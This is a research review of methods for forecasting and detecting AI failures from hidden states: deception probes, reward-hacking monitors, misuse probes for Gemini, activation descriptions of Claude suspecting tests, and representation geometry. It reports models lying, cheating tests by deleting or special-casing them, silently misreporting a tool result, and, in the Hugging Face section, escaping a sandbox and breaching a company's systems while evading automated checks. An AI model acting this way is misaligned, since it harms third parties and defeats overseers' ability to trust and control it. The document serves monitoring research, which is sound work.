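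A predictor with an AUROC of 0.972 can still raise this many false alarms because ordinary steps far outnumber pre-failure ones. Suppose a failed run has 500 steps, 16 of which are pre-failure. The predictor might catch 14 of those 16 and wrongly flag 5% of the other 484, or about 24 steps. Only 14 of its 38 flags, or 37%, would then be correct. After the switch to camera jitter, only about one flag in 16 is correct on average.

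Mahato and Ren also counted warnings on runs with an undisturbed camera. With a threshold set on those same runs, the probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some may have been justified, because the robot failed 43% of the time even without a disturbance, but three warnings are too many for a single failure.

The score of 0.972 is probably inflated as well. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so some test runs may nearly repeat training runs. Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that the hidden states can be separated after the fact. A step counter might also have done well, because when the software recognised no specific error in a failed run, the time limit was recorded as the moment of failure. Action disagreement did no better than guessing, so it was too weak a baseline to show what the hidden states add.

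Other robot studies suggest better designs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trains its probe on states from before the failure, hypothesizing that a probe trained on later states would learn only what a failed run looks like. *ActProbe* (2026) uses a network of about 24,000 parameters to predict failure from the robot's planned actions instead of hidden states. It reports more reliable transfer to new tasks than earlier hidden-state probes, which makes it a more serious competitor to them than action disagreement is.

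### Drift over a conversation

A chatbot can also go wrong gradually over many turns. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the hidden states that measures how far a model has moved from its usual helpful character. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the hidden states over each role's responses. This axis is the model's average state during normal behaviour minus the average over the roles.

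They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model as the user. During coding and writing help, the models stayed near the Assistant end. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, all three moved well away from it.

The data fit a quick reaction better than the slow slide that "drift" suggests. An embedding of the user's latest message, computed by a separate small model, explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written. Anyone who can read the conversation could therefore predict a good part of this internal signal without access to the model.

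Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position on the Assistant axis predicts harm by giving models a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then a harmful request in the second. The position during the first turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful replies in the second (0.39 to 0.52), accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies. A text classifier that read the role description could use that difference, and Lu and colleagues don't compare the axis with one. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, so the axis seems better at identifying conversations that are safe to ignore than at identifying those that will turn harmful.

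## Deception and reward hacking in staged tests and in use

Misconduct could be easier to predict than an honest mistake. When a model gives a wrong birth year, its hidden states may contain nothing that marks the year as wrong. But a model that lies must have computed something about the truth it avoids, and a coding agent that cheats by deleting a failing test must have identified the test as an obstacle. A probe might detect this information before the model acts.

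However, the internal sign of deception might appear only as the model writes the lie, when a probe could detect the lie but not forecast it. Most of the evidence on deception is about detection. Much of it also comes from models that researchers instructed to lie, and those lies can be forecast from the instruction without a probe.

### Probes trained on lies told to order

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published the best-known deception probe in 2025, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. The researchers put factual statements after an instruction to be honest or to deceive, and trained a linear probe on the model's hidden states to tell which instruction it had been given. They scored each new reply by averaging the probe's output over its tokens. They tested the probe on Llama-3.3-70B in scenarios such as concealing insider trading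 and deliberately doing badly on a test, and reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless replies, the probe caught 96% of the deceptive replies in a set of role-playing scenarios.

The AUROCs may well be right, but the catch rate seems too high. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute and could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of all token scores, pooled across the harmless replies. To flag 1% of harmless replies, it should use the 99th percentile of each reply's average score. With that correction, the catch rate falls to 73.2%.

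The two thresholds can differ when some replies are short. Suppose 95 harmless replies have 200 tokens each, with no token scoring above 1, and another five have four tokens each, all scoring 3. Only 20 of the 19,020 tokens score 3, so the 99th percentile of the tokens is at most 1. A threshold of 1 flags all five short replies, so the false-alarm rate is 5% instead of 1%.

### Lies that nobody asked for

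A monitor in use would have to catch lies that the prompt doesn't ask for. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on several kinds of lie from four open-weight models. In the simplest kind, researchers tell the model to deceive, and it gives a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses three other kinds to test whether a probe detects lying in general:

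- A user states a harmful purpose, and the model denies knowing an answer that it knows.
- Under similar pressure, the model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions.
- The model claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

Apollo-style probes and classifiers that use only output probabilities were both close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings. *Liars' Bench* found that detectors struggle most where the transcript alone doesn't reveal whether the model lied. For example, researchers trained one set of models to assume that the user has a particular gender and to deny it when asked. An honest model would give much the same denial, so the text contains almost no evidence of the lie. Access to hidden states should be most useful in cases like this.

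Some of these failures may not reflect a weakness in the probes, because the models may not have been lying. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Training a model to claim that the sky is green may change what it represents as true, or teach it to make the claim by reflex, without any internal contradiction. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They also found wrong labels in the settings where a user states a harmful purpose.

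A model prompted to lie by playing a character may treat the character's false claims as true while it plays the role. Even when the model does represent the truth, its hidden states also contain the instruction to lie, so a probe can learn to detect that instruction and then fail to detect lies that have another cause.

To produce models that lie more convincingly, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that reason before answering. Each version hides something in its answers but writes about it openly in its reasoning. One assumes that the user is female. It translates "I was very pleased" into French using the feminine form, *contente*, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. They kept only replies whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, and checked that the belief also affected unfamiliar tasks. The gender models based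 on Qwen 3.6 acted on it in 78% of new cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60%.

The table compares three detectors on these models and on the original Qwen models when told to lie. The figures are medians, and guessing scores 0.50 on both measures.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
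| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Output probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo-style probe has an AUROC of 0.75 on the models trained to lie, so its threshold partly explains why it looks useless by balanced accuracy. Cooney and colleagues set every threshold using ordinary replies, as a developer would have to do without examples of the lies to be caught.

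To find the cause of the drop, they also described the gender behaviour in a prompt instead of training it in. The Apollo-style probe was near chance even then, so it seems to detect this type of lie poorly whether the model is prompted or trained to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its later drop.

GPT-5.5 Pro, which read both the reasoning and the reply, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars. That is much better than either probe, but the comparison heavily favours GPT-5.5 Pro because Cooney and colleagues had discarded every reply whose reasoning didn't reveal the tested model's belief. Lies would be much harder to detect from text if the tested model kept its belief out of its reasoning.

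Across 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. However, this test used only prompted lies. None of these results shows how early a lie could be forecast, because the Apollo-style probe averages over a finished reply and the other probe needs a follow-up question.

### Reward hacking in code

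We can identify reward hacking without knowing what the model believes, because anyone can inspect the code and see whether the agent cheated. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B programming problems with a file of visible tests. The model had up to three turns of at most 600 tokens each to make the tests pass. In one version it could edit the tests. In the other it could change only its solution, but it could still cheat by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs.

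They collected 173,561 runs. Another language model, GPT-5.4, labelled most of them using the problem, the files and the test results, and a rule labelled the rest as honest. A second model's labels matched on 95.9% of an earlier set of runs. A person who checked 305 test runs with a language model's help agreed on 97%.

A run counts as a hack if the agent tried to cheat, whether or not the attempt worked. If only successful cheating counted, a run where the agent deleted one failing test but another test still failed would get the same label as an honest failure. A monitor would then learn to treat test deletion as harmless whenever it didn't work. Where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained on successful hacks ranked attempted hacks with an AUROC of 0.133 to 0.650, compared with 0.946 to 0.998 for monitors trained on attempts.

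The main hidden-state monitor scores every token and averages the eight highest scores, so a single suspicious line can be enough to flag the code even if the rest is legitimate. The table compares this monitor with alternatives on problems that were not in the training data. Jiang and colleagues apply the within-question test, calculating an AUROC for each problem and averaging the results.

| Monitor | Editable tests | Read-only tests | All | Added time |
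|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states while writing | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 | 3.2 ms |
| 22 features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 | 1.2 ms |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.946 | 0.967 | 0.953 | 0.8 ms |
| Qwen3-8B prompted as a judge | 0.672 | 0.995 | 0.785 | 35.7 ms |
| Hidden states and file features | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 8.4 ms |

The hidden states and the 22 file features are about equally accurate overall. The features are better when the agent can edit the tests, partly because they compare the old and new test files, and GPT-5.4 had the same comparison when it assigned the labels. The hidden states are better when the cheating is in the solution itself. Combining the two works best, so the hidden states add some information beyond the visible files.

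The prompted judge is about eleven times slower than the hidden-state monitor and much less accurate when the tests are editable. But the judge is the same 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the code, and it was not trained as a judge. This comparison can't show whether a probe beats a strong language model that reads the transcript, because such a model supplied most of the labels.

All the scores in the table are for detection after the turn is complete. Jiang and colleagues also scored the unfinished final turn.

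| Share of final turn written | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 75% | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 90% | 0.975 | 0.995 |

The score of 0.887 after at most 60 tokens may partly reflect evidence from earlier turns, which the monitor can also use. The model receives the current test file at each turn, so if it weakened the tests in its first turn, the prompt for its second already contains the evidence. With read-only tests, the score starts fairly close to chance and climbs as the code appears, as we would expect if the monitor mostly detects cheating as the model writes it. Jiang and colleagues state that these results don't establish detection before the act. Their labels don't mark where each hack begins, so the lead time is unknown.

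The prompts also encouraged cheating by telling the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary". Jiang and colleagues therefore removed the encouragement and reused the monitor unchanged. With read-only tests, only 37 of 4,000 runs were hacks. At a threshold that had flagged 1% of honest runs in the main test, the monitor caught 73% of the hacks and flagged about 0.1% of the honest runs. That is about 27 correct alarms and four false ones, which is very good for such a rare failure, though 37 hacks on ten problems is a small sample. With editable tests, the model cheated about as often as before, and the monitor caught 82% of the hacks and flagged 3% of the honest runs.

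Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, examined when the signal appears. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on examples of reward hacking and trained classifiers to score each token as the models reasoned. The score peaked early in the reasoning for Llama and late for Qwen. For Falcon, when it peaked depended on how many of the training examples showed reward hacking.

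The early peak in Llama may not be a forecast of reward hacking. The training labels record whether the text came from a version of the model trained to hack or an ordinary one, not whether a particular passage contains a hack. The classifier may therefore detect a trait acquired in fine-tuning that is present from the first token, even in a response where the model goes on to behave well. Wilhelm and colleagues found that the monitor's classifications agree fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, but this agreement is for whole responses, so it doesn't show that the early scores predict which responses will be hacks.

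If a developer uses probe scores to discourage cheating during training, the model can learn to avoid detection by the probe instead of learning not to cheat.

### Probes on requests to Gemini

Google already uses probes in its Gemini products, but to monitor users rather than the model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes are applied to the prompt, so they can flag a request before Gemini replies. A flag doesn't predict Gemini's behaviour, because Gemini might refuse the request anyway.

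Long prompts were the hardest problem. Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests in prompts that contained whole code repositories, often more than 900,000 tokens long. A probe that averages over all tokens will miss these requests. For example, if 50 harmful tokens score +10 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is about −0.999, and the prompt looks harmless.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one such token. Kramár and colleagues compromised by computing weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest.

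| Classifier | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, disguised as stories | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Probe using highest scores | 44.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 21.93% |
| Probe using ten-token windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
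| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reading the prompt | 0.2% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |

The weighted error combines nine tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this measure, the window probe comes close to Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier and beats the smaller Flash-Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The reason to use the probe is therefore its low cost. Flash reads only the text and is at least as accurate, so the comparison gives no reason to think that the hidden states hold information about the request that the text doesn't.

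In the best arrangement, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error are wide and overlap.

No classifier in the table is secure against someone trying to get past it. The window probe missed 42.5% of the disguised attacks, which are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. The probe that uses the highest scores caught nearly all of these attacks, but it also flagged a large share of harmless prompts.

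### Suspicion that Claude did not state

A probe can only look for the property it was trained on. Researchers at Anthropic wanted a method that might also reveal something they hadn't thought to look for, and used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and a second to reconstruct the hidden state from the description alone. The training minimises

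$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $V(h)$ is the description and $R$ turns the description back into a vector. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse. The finished systems recover about 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the transcript examined, Claude declined to do so, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. However, the descriptions of its hidden states included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Such suspicion matters because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in use.

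Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this was by taking descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript. They counted a transcript as suspicious if at least one of them referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts were suspicious on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test. Of 50 transcripts of real coding work, two counted as suspicious, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

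Because one hit in 50 is enough for a transcript to qualify, about 5% of transcripts would qualify even if descriptions mistakenly referred to an evaluation for only one token in 1,000. The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text, such as invented names and quotations, so a single claim about a test is weak evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a better argument for the measure by showing that it changes as expected. It was never higher, and usually lower, after they made test prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell when they pushed the hidden states towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. They use it to compare evaluations, not as the probability that Claude represents a situation as a test.

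The descriptions can also miss what Claude says outright. On the blackmail evaluation, Claude stated its suspicion in more transcripts than the descriptions revealed. The 50 tokens described came from responses thousands of tokens long, but even descriptions at tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it.

The study doesn't examine whether suspicion of a test predicts misconduct, but two of its other cases are closer to a forecast. In the first, researchers gave Claude an arithmetic problem and a software tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where Claude misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that Claude registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate analysis showed that Claude had computed an answer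 ending in 91 before it called the tool. Someone who could read its hidden states might therefore have predicted the number it would report, but not the deception.

In the second case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In five transcripts, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to (Russian, for example) well before it wrote a word of it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This is a real internal warning in a large commercial model, and it led the researchers to faulty training data. However, it concerns an error rather than misconduct, and five transcripts chosen because they went wrong can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

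### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most consequential warning in this area would have come from models' written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report states that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team "more than a day before" the breach.

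The models reached the public internet on July 8, found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19. An alert about the models' first steps outside their environment would have detected that misconduct and could, in effect, have forecast the larger intrusion that followed.

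The claim is about a monitor that OpenAI expanded after the incident, when it already knew what to look for. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor. The report also doesn't compare it with a probe on hidden states, so it can't show which would have warned earlier.

Reading the models' written reasoning probably would have revealed the cheating in this case, because OpenAI says they were "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that assessed the incident independently, found that the models evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding humans.

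In the coding experiments from *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), other models wrote code that contained a reward hack, while their reasoning left it out or presented it as legitimate. A monitor of hidden states could be most useful for runs like these, but it would need testing on them specifically.

A much simpler predictor, whether any model had ever solved the task, might also have helped. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. The models exchanged information on an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Anyone with the past results could have used them to decide which runs to watch most closely.

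OpenAI also had real alarms but didn't stop the models in time, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to the same hacking evaluation and advised that the run could continue. After an outage on July 4, they found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They closed the routes they knew about and resumed the evaluations on July 7, a day before the models got out again.

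## Forecasting a whole model's behaviour from its geometry

A developer who is choosing between two models, or deciding which tests to write, has no run to monitor yet, so the useful forecast is how well the model as a whole will handle unfamiliar kinds of data. Lee and colleagues argue that a model's internals could help by pointing to failures that existing tests don't cover. But here too there is a simpler alternative, the model's accuracy on familiar data, which every developer already measures.

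### How much room a class takes up

Chou and colleagues record the hidden states of image classifiers at the last layer before the output. The states for all the images of one class, such as cats, form a cloud. The network tells classes apart by placing flat boundaries between the clouds, so the clouds' shapes affect how easily it can separate them.

Suppose we project two clouds onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions. If the clouds are compact and far apart, a flat boundary through the origin will probably still separate them. The *critical dimension* $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions at which a boundary can separate the clouds after at least half of the random projections. A low value means that the classes are easy to separate. The idea comes from *manifold capacity theory*, a theory from statistical physics about how many classes a network can tell apart with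 a given number of neurons. Chou and colleagues break the critical dimension into parts:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P \cdot D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}} \, (1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}$$

- $P$ is the number of clouds. Chou and colleagues compare two classes at a time, so it is 2.
- $D_{\text{eff}}$, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads. For unrelated, randomly placed spheres it is simply the dimension of the spheres.
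- $R_{\text{eff}}$, the effective radius, is the cloud's spread relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. If the radius falls from 1 to 0.5, the bracket grows from 2 to 5, so the clouds need less than half as many dimensions.
- $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, the utility, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than was useful. Without it, the formula would imply that clouds shrunk to single points need no dimensions at all. In fact, two points still need at least one. Utility falls towards 0 as the clouds shrink, which cancels the false gain.

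Chou and colleagues weight the points in a cloud by drawing many random directions and finding, for each one, the point that matters most for the separation. Points near another class are selected often. A support vector machine is similar in that its boundary depends only on the examples closest to it.

The formula is true by construction because each of the three measures is a ratio of the same few averages, which cancel when the measures are combined. An experiment could still refute the claim that dimension and utility predict how well a model will do on new classes.

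Surprisingly, Chou and colleagues found that networks with lower-dimensional class clouds do *worse* on new classes, although low dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate. They attribute this to overspecialisation. For example, a network that only has to tell cats from trucks can discard information about fur, and will then be bad at telling breeds of cat apart. The rule applies only among networks that have learned their original task about equally well, because an untrained network also has class clouds of very high dimension, but its features transfer badly.

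### From small networks to ImageNet

Chou and colleagues first tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained five kinds of network with two optimisers, 16 combinations of settings and three random seeds. All the networks scored above 99% on the training images and between 88% and 95% on test images. The researchers then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its hidden states to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Their outcome is this classifier's accuracy, which measures how useful the network's features are for other classes, not how often the original network makes mistakes.

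Networks with nearly the same test accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ widely on CIFAR-100. Effective dimension and utility predicted these differences consistently across architectures, while test accuracy predicted them only weakly. However, the participation ratio of each class's activations was also a strong predictor, so the theory may add little to this simpler measure.

The ranking of the predictors reverses for more ordinary changes to the images. When Chou and colleagues tested models on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, added fog or altered brightness, accuracy on clean images was the best predictor of accuracy on the damaged ones, though not always a reliable one. For a developer worried about poor camera images, test accuracy is therefore a better first check than geometry.

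The more practical test uses 20 architectures from PyTorch, a software library. PyTorch offers an older and a newer set of weights for each, and the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Chou and colleagues tried to predict which set of weights would transfer better to nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. They made a prediction only when dimension and utility both favoured the same set by more than the measurement error. They report that 92 of 126 predictions were correct, or 73%, compared with 37% for choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy.

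The 37% is a weak baseline. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet, so choosing by accuracy means always choosing the newer weights. A rule that is right 37% of the time becomes useful when reversed, which here means always choosing the older weights. The paper's results can be used to check how well that would work. They include 14 pairs of weights, although the text gives the number as 15, and 14 pairs on nine datasets make up the 126 comparisons.

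| Pairs of weights | Geometry correct | Always older correct | Always newer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten convolutional networks | 72 of 90 | 72 of 90 | 18 of 90 |
| Three vision transformers | 12 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 14 of 27 |
| WideResNet | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Total | 92 (73%) | 85 (67%) | 40 (32%) |

(One comparison is a tie, which counts as wrong for every rule.)

Always choosing the older weights is right 67% of the time. Choosing by geometry gives the same result for 13 of the 14 pairs, so its whole advantage over that rule comes from WideResNet, where it correctly picks the newer weights. On the three vision transformers, it is right slightly less than half the time. The 126 comparisons are also far from independent, because eight of the 14 pairs belong to one family of networks, RegNet, and the newer weights often share changes in the training recipe.

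The geometry may have been informative even for the six architectures where it gave no prediction. The 37% figure matches 67 of the 180 comparisons across all 20 architectures. If it was calculated that way, the newer weights won about 27 of the 54 comparisons for those six, so neither set of weights was better overall. A rule that gives no prediction when the two sets perform about equally is useful, but six architectures are too few to show that this one does so reliably.

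Other geometric measures did about as well, with 62% to 76% of predictions correct. The choice of weights mattered less when Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the entire network on flowers or cars. Both sets of weights led to similar final accuracy, though the network sometimes learned faster at the start with the older weights.

### Is a higher dimension better?

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, reports what looks like the same finding for 52 ImageNet classifiers. Classifiers with a higher effective dimension at the last layer tend to have higher ImageNet accuracy, with a correlation of 0.50, or 0.67 after adjusting for the number of parameters. Yadav measures effective dimension by the participation ratio, calculated from 2,000 images without using their labels.

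The two studies seem to conflict when the outcome being predicted is accuracy on *familiar* classes. In 13 of the 14 pairs that Chou and colleagues list, the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy have the *lower* effective dimension.

Both results can be right, though neither confirms the other, because Chou and colleagues measure each class's cloud separately, whereas Yadav pools all the classes into one cloud. Suppose a network squeezes each of three classes into a single point, at $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. No class has any spread, but the pooled points lie evenly in a plane, so the pooled dimension is 2. For $K$ such points at equal distances from each other, it is $K - 1$. A network that separates 1,000 classes well could therefore have tiny class clouds and a very high pooled dimension.

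The same arithmetic may explain why the correlation between dimension and accuracy changes sign within Yadav's results. Among eight text models that Yadav fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative, those with a higher dimension are less accurate, with a correlation of −0.96. Perfectly compact classes would give a pooled dimension of 1 in this task. The most accurate model has 1.27 and the least accurate has 4.43. On a three-class task, where compact classes would give 2, the most accurate of four models has 1.89 and the others have more than 3. In 11 image networks trained on ten classes, where compact classes would give 9, the dimension rises with accuracy, from 1.9 to 4.2.

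Yadav presents these results as evidence for one general relationship, but a developer who measures a pooled dimension of 3 would need to know the number of classes before deciding whether to worry. Even knowing that isn't always enough. On the ten-class task, one of Yadav's ResNet18 networks has a dimension of 4.1 and an accuracy of 94.4%, while another has a dimension of 9.8 and an accuracy of 86.8%.

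Yadav also claims a causal link between dimension and accuracy, because adding noise to the hidden states raised the dimension and lowered accuracy. However, noise would probably lower accuracy whatever its effect on the dimension. In ResNet18, it raised the dimension from 9.8 to 228.8 but lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, whereas DenseNet121's accuracy fell by 75.7 points. When Yadav instead removed the weakest directions from the hidden states, the dimension fell slightly and accuracy hardly changed.

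The evidence doesn't extend to models that generate text. Yadav measured the geometry of 15 such models on news articles but didn't measure their accuracy. The reported correlation of 0.69 is between the dimension at the last layer and the log of its ratio to the dimension at the first layer. Both quantities include the last layer's dimension, so we should expect some correlation.

*More Than a Toy* (2022) suggests that a count of dimensions leaves out how well a model's features align with the task. The study compared pretrained image networks with randomly initialised ones, using features derived from each network's gradients. The pretrained features had the higher effective dimension, so a simpler representation can't be why pretraining helps. Pretraining did improve alignment, meaning that the labels varied mostly along the features' strongest directions. Measuring alignment requires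 labels for the new task, which a developer making a forecast may not have.

### Concepts that lie too close together

A language model can answer correctly about each of two facts and still fail a question that combines them. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict which combinations will fail without running the model on the combined question. They use the angles between the model's representations of the concepts.

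Lu and colleagues start from *superposition*, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Suppose two features have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. If both are present at strength 1, the hidden state is $(1.8, 0.6)$. Projecting it onto the first direction gives 1.8 instead of 1, because the second feature adds 0.8. If the directions were perpendicular, the projection would give exactly 1. A perfect decoder could still recover both strengths, as long as few features were active at once and there was no noise. Lu and colleagues assume that real models decode imperfectly and make more mistakes when the directions are close.

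Their score, *compositional interference*, takes each feature in the combination, adds up the absolute cosines between its direction and the others, and divides by the number of features. The score is the largest result:

$$\mathrm{CI} = \max_i \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \neq i} \lvert \cos(a_i, a_j) \rvert$$

$a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $n$ is the number of features. If three features have pairwise absolute cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their sums are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the score is 0.9/3 = 0.3. For two features, the score is half their absolute cosine.

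The first test used small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". In settings where the models neither succeeded nor failed almost every time, higher interference usually went with more failures, but the correlations were modest. The strongest correlation between interference and success was −0.28. Lu and colleagues had the complete training data, so they could also check two simpler predictors: how often the words in a command appeared in training and how often they appeared together. Interference correlated more strongly with success than these predictors did in 11 of 13 settings.

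They then tested whether the forecast requires a model's own geometry, a question similar to the one tested for single answers by comparing self-probes with peer probes. They trained models on identical data, changing only the random seed, and kept 75 that still made enough mistakes. For each model, they ranked all 75 sets of angles by how well each set predicted that model's failures, from 1 (worst) to 75 (best). The model's own angles had an average rank of 42, compared with 38 expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of the information in the angles seems to be common to any model trained on the same data.

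### Two-step questions and other languages

For large models, Lu and colleagues used questions such as "the birth year of the author of *1984*", keeping only those where the model could answer both steps separately. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each single-step question and computed the interference between the two.

For Llama-3.2-3B, the reported correlation between interference and accuracy is −0.855 when questions are grouped by similar interference. For individual questions, the correlation is −0.210, so interference accounts for about 4% of the variation in success.

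Averaging over groups can produce a gap that large by itself. Suppose ten equal groups of questions have success rates of 8%, 11%, 14% and so on up to 35%. Group number then correlates perfectly with the group's success rate, but its correlation with success on individual questions is only 0.21. The high figure shows that the trend is steady, but not that anyone could predict the outcome of a given question with much confidence.

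The AUPRC, which would equal the failure rate for random scores, tells a similar story.

| Model | Correlation, single questions | Failure rate | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.210 | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| OLMo-7B | −0.146 | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.207 | 0.603 | 0.699 |

The result also depends on correcting for clusters in the hidden states. States for the same type of question cluster together, and these clusters can dominate the angles, so Lu and colleagues first subtract each cluster's average. Without this step, the correlation for Llama changes sign, to +0.178, and the forecast does slightly worse than random scores. They have a reasonable explanation, since the relationship is negative within each pair of clusters and disappears only when the pairs are mixed. But they found Llama's clusters by inspecting plots of the hidden states, rather than with an algorithm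 as they did for the other two models, and a different grouping might give a different forecast.

In another experiment, they predicted whether a model could recall a fact in another language. They compared the hidden state for the English question with a subspace that captures most of the variation in ordinary text in the target language. The method could save the most work here, because testing 500 facts in ten languages would take 5,000 translated questions, while the forecast needs only the 500 English questions and ten samples of text.

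On Llama-3.2-3B, the forecast beat random scores in all ten languages. The gain was largest for Dutch, where the failure rate was 0.219 and the AUPRC was 0.419. On Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, it beat random scores in 19 of 20 cases, all except Qwen on Chinese. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen may store some facts directly in Chinese, which would make the angle to the English version irrelevant.

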